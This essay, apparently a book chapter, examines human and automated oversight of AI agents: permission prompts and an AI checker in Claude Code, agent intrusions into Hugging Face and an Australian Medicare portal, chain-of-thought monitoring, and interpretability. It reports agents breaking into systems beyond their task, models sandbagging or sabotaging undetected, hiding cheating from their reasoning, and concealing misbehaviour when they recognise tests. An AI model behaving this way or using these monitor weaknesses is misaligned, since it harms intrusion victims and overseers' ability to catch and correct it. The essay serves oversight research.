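Summer Yue's agent could have asked her before each deletion. Coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer, already ask for this kind of approval many times a day, and their makers keep records of the answers. Those records and a large experiment from August 2026 are probably the best measurements anyone has of a human in the loop.

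### How a permission prompt works

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer types a request in ordinary words, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes or stops to ask a question. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default setting, in which the agent asks for approval before changing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to erasing them). The programmer sees the command and can approve it, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about such commands.

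Approving each action is a strict form of human in the loop, and it gives the user many approval requests to answer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred, though some of these, such as reading a file, need no approval.

Approval requests can be harder to judge than they look. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete some of them. The user may only have wanted to delete the copies on their own computer, but the command appears on the screen as one line of text that seems to do what they asked.

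### The dangerous command that most people approved

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for the August experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether an action may go ahead.

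People refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, so the rest of this table can be calculated.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the automated checker would have helped very little. People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. If people's mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. The numbers are small, but people seem more likely to miss commands that auto mode also misses, much as lookalikes in face recognition can fool both people and software.

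The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

These percentages are catch rates, so they can be used as d in p(1 − d). If 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones.

| Who checks | Catch rate d | Dangerous actions that get through |
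|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 100 |
| A person, early in the session | 17% | 83 |
| A person, on average | 13.6% | 86 |
| A person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 95 |
| Auto mode | 89% | 11 |
| Auto mode and a person | 89.6% | 10 |

Bainbridge would have expected the decline from 17% to 5%. But the decline lets through only 12 more of every 100 dangerous actions, because the testers caught few even at the start. An agent checked by the average tester would be as safe as the same agent with auto mode only if it made dangerous mistakes about one eighth as often.

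Anthropic sells the product and benefits from this result. Fewer prompts let the agent work for longer, and the company says that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a programmer who could lose a week's work would probably read more carefully than someone paid to complete a session in a test environment. However, the testers knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual. The decline over the session could partly reflect a change in who was still answering, since people who click quickly get through 50 prompts sooner.

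I doubt these problems explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%, but they are good reasons not to assume that an engineer responsible for a live database catches only one dangerous command in seven.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. The company looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. With auto mode the figure was 2.4%. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that would have lowered the auto mode figure.

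The independent software developer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is a better answer than constant approvals, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

### What programmers do with the prompts

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most commands are safe. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention, because it measures what people do when they should refuse.

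Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read them. A plan describes what the agent will build, and the person who asked for it usually has an opinion about that, while most people have no opinion about the exact form of a shell command. Similarly, in Anthropic's June study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

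Many users were already letting the agent act without asking them before auto mode became the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. The 97% figure therefore excludes the many commands that the program never asked about.

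Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupted it more often, with interruptions rising from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

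One reading is that people stop paying attention. The agent behaves well for weeks, they come to trust it, and they switch off the prompts because reading them never seems to matter. The extra interruptions don't rule this out, because once the prompts are off, people have to interrupt the agent to redirect it instead of doing so at the next prompt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also reports that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns.

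Anthropic prefers the other reading, that experienced users supervise better because they no longer check trivial steps and intervene when the work goes wrong. If they had stopped watching, we would not expect them to interrupt more often than before. Anthropic concedes that they may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that programming is unusually easy to supervise this way, since people can test code before they use it.

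Users' reasons for interrupting help to choose between the two readings. In 32% of cases they wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds. None of the five most common reasons was specifically about danger. People seem to be supervising the quality and progress of the work, which supports Anthropic's reading, but they might still miss a harmful command among a hundred ordinary ones.

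Both readings can be true of the same person. A good test would be to insert a dangerous action into the sessions of people who have turned off approval prompts and count how many interrupt it before it finishes. Neither study did this. I expect few would interrupt in time, because deleting a folder can take less time than reading the command.

Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The August experiment supports that advice, but it doesn't show that watching an agent and interrupting it works well enough to replace approval. The company replaced approval mainly with another AI model.

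### When a second AI does the checking

Auto mode lets the agent read files without a check. It also leaves edits to files inside the user's project unchecked, because the user can review and undo them later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the checking model. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first one blocked.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence what it approves. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

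When the checker blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program goes back to manual approval. This is a sensible last resort, but it means that a person who may have been paying little attention has to take over the sessions with the most problems, the kind of takeover Bainbridge warned about.

Before the August experiment, Anthropic had tested the checker on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was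 "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, focused on that weakness. It gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not, such as a request to clean up old branches. Of the agent's actions that went too far, 81% got through. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the checker never examines, and the agent could sometimes edit a file instead of running a command to get the same result. Even among the actions it did examine, the checker missed 70% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

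Ji and colleagues deliberately made the tasks ambiguous, and they say their figures don't contradict Anthropic's because the workloads differ. They also tested an early version of the checker, and Anthropic has since given it more information, such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. Even so, the result is a useful guide to where people are still needed. No checker can tell from "clean up old branches" alone which branches the user meant, but the user can answer in a few seconds if the agent asks.

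A person who answers that question contributes something the software lacks, like the Allegheny hotline workers who had heard the caller's account, while someone approving the 60th command of the afternoon mostly adds nothing new. Claude Code already asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic admits that it may not ask at the right moments.

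Anthropic does most of the testing of auto mode's checker itself. It also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode, and used the results to strengthen it. Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is a better method than a company testing its own product, but Anthropic still chose the tester and published the results. Other companies' figures can be less informative. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its checker blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, but nobody can work out what share of dangerous actions it catches without knowing how many of the reviewed actions were dangerous.

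Spot checks would probably not find the misses either. In the example above, about 11 dangerous actions get through in every 100,000. An auditor who checked 1,000 approved actions at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding even one of them. Planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its testers, works far better because the auditor knows how many there are to catch. An outside body could regularly test every company's checker this way.

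The automatic checker's reliability matters more as fewer people choose their own checker. Claude Code's auto mode became the default for individual and small-team subscribers in August, and by 12 November new interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can switch back to manual approval, add rules about what the agent must never do, approve plans and stop the agent. These are real controls, and probably better than the approval prompts were for most people. But a blind spot in one checker now affects everyone who uses it, whereas people approving actions themselves make different mistakes.

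Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment gives some reason to worry about that advice, but it measured how people ordinarily click through approvals, not how well they review carefully. No one yet knows how much a careful reviewer with enough time would catch.

### How long people took to notice

If people don't approve each of an agent's actions, control depends on how quickly somebody notices that the agent has gone wrong. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long that can take. In both, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training or testing agents that got into other organizations' computer systems. The agents had fewer safeguards than the company's public products.

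| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act | 8 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovers it | Alert on 19 July, connection made on 20 July | 11 or 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of the intrusion | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |
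| Main immediate response | OpenAI shuts down the models by 25 July | The agency takes the portal offline on 15 September |
| Time from first act to discovery by OpenAI | 12 days | 54 days |

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, lists several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, they took an affected system offline, and testing resumed two days later.

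On 8 July agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, according to Fortune (2026), and counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A person spending ten seconds approving or refusing each action would have needed about 49 hours.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack to itself until 20 July, after another alert about activity inside its own systems.

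OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, just as Knight Capital could have disconnected its router. But nobody connected the warning signs. The staff who handled the July alert didn't understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. Someone looking only at the June alert might reasonably have thought that odd behaviour was normal in a test of hacking ability.

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, although it found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) in late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously,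 a test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person, like the automatic limits in trading.

OpenAI also says that its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company reached this conclusion after improving its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and an attack is easier to detect once you know what it looked like.

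OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to examine the incident independently. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which includes the attack but leaves out the warnings in May and June, the alert on 5 July, and the week it took OpenAI to find out. The two groups therefore studied what the agents did, and OpenAI itself reviewed why people had missed it. A later Fortune article (2026) describes an earlier episode on a German wiki that OpenAI apparently never disclosed.

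In the second incident, an agent researching spending on medicines got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. This happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). The harm was small. The agent obtained non-public statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the access at the time. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity after the Hugging Face attack, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails released in November, describes what followed. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.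 Staff saw the message a day and a half later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

The agency rated the incident as low impact, which was fair given the data stolen. That rating may explain why the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. A rating based only on the data doesn't reflect that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to, or that its maker hadn't noticed for almost eight weeks.

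Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that OpenAI delayed the release of a new model days later because of safety concerns. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. He said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours. Even if the 48 hours ran only from the discovery, OpenAI gave notice far faster than in the Medicare case, when it took a month.

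On 10 November Albanese accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, including a duty for AI companies to report such incidents by a fixed deadline. In the Medicare case, 88 days passed between the agent's access and the portal going offline. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the access and another 29 to report it, and the agency took five more to take the portal offline. A strict reporting deadline would have saved most of the 29 days but none of the 54, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the access. The review also suggested a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, which would give them a stronger reason to look for incidents sooner.

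## Reading an AI model's reasoning

OpenAI claims that reading its agents' reasoning would have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack. This assumes that the text a model writes while it works shows what it is doing. Researchers also look for a model's reasons in its internal activity, which is much harder to read but doesn't rely on what the model writes. They need these methods because reading the program itself doesn't reveal the model's reasons.

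### Why the code contains no reasons

An engineer who read the code of Knight Capital's router could find Power Peg, because a person had written down what it did. The code of a large language model mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. Training adjusts many of these numbers, called parameters, in a huge number of small steps, and they hold what the model has learned. DeepSeek's R1, the model whose reasoning texts researchers sorted in the simulated fund experiment, has 671 billion parameters (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). Reading them at one per second would take more than 21,000 years and teach the reader almost nothing, since a single parameter takes part in many unrelated calculations.

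A complete log doesn't solve the problem either. It would record every multiplication behind an answer, but it wouldn't contain a readable reason such as "this applicant's income is irregular".

### What a chain of thought can reveal

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually does a fixed number of calculation steps for each token. To solve a problem that needs a longer sequence of steps, it has to spread the work over many tokens and write down intermediate results as it goes. A model planning something complicated, such as sabotaging a program without being noticed, will therefore probably have to write down part of the plan.

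*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives another reason to read this text. It may contain things the model was trained to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. If training rewards only the answer, the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look acceptable. Companies therefore use a second AI model, called a monitor, to read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and answers.

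But such training doesn't push the text to be accurate either. A correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning describes how the model reached it, and the model can do easy steps without writing them down. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found inaccurate reasoning on ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when asked the reverse, with a different plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, but their text still wasn't always faithful to what had produced the answer.

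Many researchers nevertheless treat the text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) surveyed papers and found that about a quarter presented chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), where a false explanation could do the most harm.

### Planting a hint

It is hard to tell whether a model has left something out of its reasoning without knowing what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore introduced a known influence. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

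faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, and an answer key obtained without permission. When a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, the models exploited them more, but Young reports that they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

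Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

These rates look much better than the earlier ones, but R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly double its previous result. Young's hints were more explicit, his definition of acknowledgment was broader, and the model may have changed since. Even within his study, the results depend heavily on how acknowledgments are counted. He used an AI judge to assess whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and separately a keyword search, with a panel of AI judges for unclear cases.

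| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the AI judge | Acknowledged, according to the keyword search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer expected by the grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

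The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion. A model might mention the professor, claim to work out the answer independently, and then agree with her. A keyword search would count that as acknowledgment, but the reasoning would mislead a reader about why the model changed its answer. Reassuringly, both methods suggest that models are fairly open about breaking rules. By the judge's count, they are least open about choosing an answer to agree with someone else or to be consistent with themselves.

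Anyone who sees only the final answer learns much less. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers.

### Easy hints and hard ones

Simple hints are an odd test of monitoring, because a model can use "the answer is A" without any reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested harder hints on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The models were given mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with hints that ranged from a plain answer to a puzzle that took several steps.

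Among 21,272 runs where a model couldn't use the clue without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown that reasoning nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one Chen and colleagues used. A model that claims to have seen the numbers in a dream, then does the clue's arithmetic in full, meets METR's standard but not theirs. The looser standard is often enough for an overseer, because the arithmetic shows that the model used the clue. More recent models, including GPT-5.5, also follow simple hints without saying so but rarely do this with complex ones.

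METR then had another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether there had been one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. That catch rate is far higher than any achieved by the human reviewers in earlier sections, but the false alarms would be a problem. If 100 of 100,000 runs involved misconduct, the monitor would catch about 99 and raise about 3,800 false alarms. At the lower false-alarm rate on the data METR had used to tune the monitor, the same calculation gives about 50, so a company that knows what its models' ordinary work looks like could probably get far fewer than 3,800.

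METR used an unnatural prompt to get the models in this study to use the clues. It also told some of them to disguise their reasoning, but it describes this pressure as modest. The bigger question is whether a model could learn to keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra and the graders

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published evidence that models were bad at controlling their reasoning, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. On 3 September, it released GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" in its technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

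According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to misconduct that takes little reasoning.

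OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also says that Astra behaves better than Sol overall, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is good news if the flags were based on the model's actions, but to the extent that they were based on its reasoning text, part of the drop could come from the same change that made Astra harder to monitor.

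The company tries to protect the reasoning text by not showing it to the automated graders that score a model's work during reinforcement learning. If a grader marks down reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a coding model for writing about its cheating, and it learned to leave the cheating out of its reasoning while often continuing to cheat.

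OpenAI hasn't always followed its own rule against showing graders a model's reasoning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, describes how the rule was broken in part of the training of some recent OpenAI models. OpenAI's analysis left it less worried about these incidents, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis. But hiding the reasoning from graders is evidently not enough, since Astra became harder to monitor while the policy was in place.

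Astra's design may also make its reasoning harder to read. It reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which sends its internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next token. This lets the model do more calculation without writing it down. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the possibility that other companies would follow and take the technique further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that called the monitoring of models' reasoning "fragile".

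Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) and identified more than 20 ways in which oversight of AI systems could get worse. They consider a model's chain of thought the most informative thing an overseer can monitor today. The institute says in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that current methods largely work well but depend on features of today's models that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text. The 25 experts disagreed about whether models that reason internally will replace those that reason in text.

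These are informed judgements rather than measurements, but Astra's reasoning became less readable within four months of the report. The institute also warned that some losses could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks them. OpenAI tracked and published Astra's loss of readability. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, recommends that every developer do the same and treat chain-of-thought monitoring as one of several layers of protection.

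OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with tools, including its reasoning. According to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's internal monitors page people who can stop the work. Those people will face the same problem that Citigroup's covering desk had with its 284 alerts, especially if most of the pages are false alarms.

### Finding a concept inside a model

If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will need to look inside the model. While it processes text, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each layer of the network updates the list. A concept usually corresponds to a pattern across the whole list, and many patterns can be present at once.

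In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in Anthropic's Claude models that stand for words the model might say. In one example, Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answered 8, presumably by thinking of a spider, but neither the sentence nor the answer contains the word "spider".

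The researchers found the pattern for each word by calculating how a tiny change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's chance of writing that word, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts to filter out the peculiarities of individual texts. They could then compare the activations at any point with all the patterns and list the words that matched best. For the sentence about webs, "spider" ranked near the top in the middle layers.

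That doesn't prove Claude used the concept, because the pattern might be present without affecting the answer. So they swapped it for another. If the spider pattern is present with strength a and the ant pattern with strength b, then

new activations = old activations + (b − a) × spider pattern + (a − b) × ant pattern.

For example, if a = 5 and b = 1, the swap sets the spider pattern to strength 1 and the ant pattern to 5, and changes nothing else. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

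The researchers compared this swap with one that exchanged the answers directly, to test whether the spider pattern simply contains part of the pattern for "8". Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

They repeated the test on 50 questions of this kind. The swap produced the expected answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A different test replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across 16 types of question. There, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

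### What the method misses

No one knows what share of a model's behaviour these word patterns explain. They account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they affect the model's answers more than that share suggests. In a test of 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping only the part of a concept that matched the word patterns changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which held most of the variation, did so in 28%.

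Some behaviour doesn't depend on the patterns. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An overseer who looked for misconduct in the word patterns might similarly miss misconduct that the model carries out as automatically as it writes Spanish.

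The method also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Other methods have gaps too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps behind individual answers and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed several hours to understand the steps, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. That is too slow for checking an agent while it works.

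Even so, the word patterns have revealed things that a reader of the output would have missed. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared inside the model, a sign that it recognized the test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed those patterns, misbehaviour that the model had concealed could come out. They also found "secretly" and "trick" inside a model trained to write malicious code. The researchers knew this model was misbehaving, so they had a good idea of what to look for, which an overseer usually won't have.

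Their experiments also support the case for reading chains of thought. Suppressing the strongest patterns damaged Claude's mathematics much more when it had to answer at once than when it could write out its working. The written steps seem to contain some of the reasoning that would otherwise be hidden.

### Can the internals be put in human terms?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic hoped for something like a brain scan for AI that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In May 2026 Taylor and colleagues wrote that companies had begun to use simple tools such as linear probes, formulas that detect one particular pattern, but judged that the more advanced methods weren't mature enough for broad use where safety depended on them.

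Some critics doubt that AI models' decisions have explanations people could follow. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Wired* in 2018 that asking people to explain their decisions means "forcing them to make up a story", and that neural networks have a similar problem. If simple rules could tell whether a picture shows a pedestrian, he said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, and doubt that anyone can compress such a large model into an explanation short enough to understand without losing what matters. In *J-Space* (2026), an outside commentator on Gurnee and colleagues' work was weary of the headlines about reading Claude's mind, and wrote, "It feels as though we have heard that claim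 several times already."

A model may also use concepts that people don't have. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about how common these are and how much they matter. People may still be able to learn some of them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, using examples of its moves rather than descriptions in words. The grandmasters then solved related positions better than before, but the study was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

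Hinton's objection is strong against anyone who hopes for a complete explanation of a decision, as a court or a refused applicant might. Overseers can use a partial one. For example, a reliable signal that a model has classified its situation as a test would be valuable even if 90% of the model's activity remained unexplained. But overseers couldn't treat the absence of that signal as proof that the model was behaving honestly, because the relevant activity might be in the part that nobody can read.

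### Does an explanation help the person who gets it?

Even when an explanation is available and accurate, people must still decide when to follow an AI system. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help them decide. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that most influenced the recommendation.

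People did better with the advice than without it, but the explanations didn't improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations that lead reviewers to accept more wrong recommendations are a problem for oversight, even when they raise average accuracy. For example, if 80 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations are right, a reviewer without explanations might accept 72 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the reviewer might accept 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The reviewer would then make 84 correct decisions instead of 82, but would also accept two more wrong recommendations.

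| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 84 |
| System's errors that get through | 10 | 12 |

The reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 50% to 40% with the explanations, but a manager who looked only at correct decisions would be pleased with them.

People respond to language models in much the same way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources they could check, or when its explanation contradicted itself, which gave them a reason to check the answer.

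In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) think that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the benefit. They gave participants mazes and an AI system that suggested the way out. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the suggestion much easier than solving the maze, and people also checked more when a correct answer earned more money. This may explain why highlighted words did so little in Bansal and colleagues' study, since participants still had to read the review. It also suggests that giving the reason for a risk score helps an official or a claimant most when they can check that reason against the file.

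Another approach is to delay the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) required some of their 199 participants to decide before seeing the system's recommendation, to wait for it, or to ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who simply received advice with an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, so a company choosing by customer satisfaction would probably pick a less effective one.

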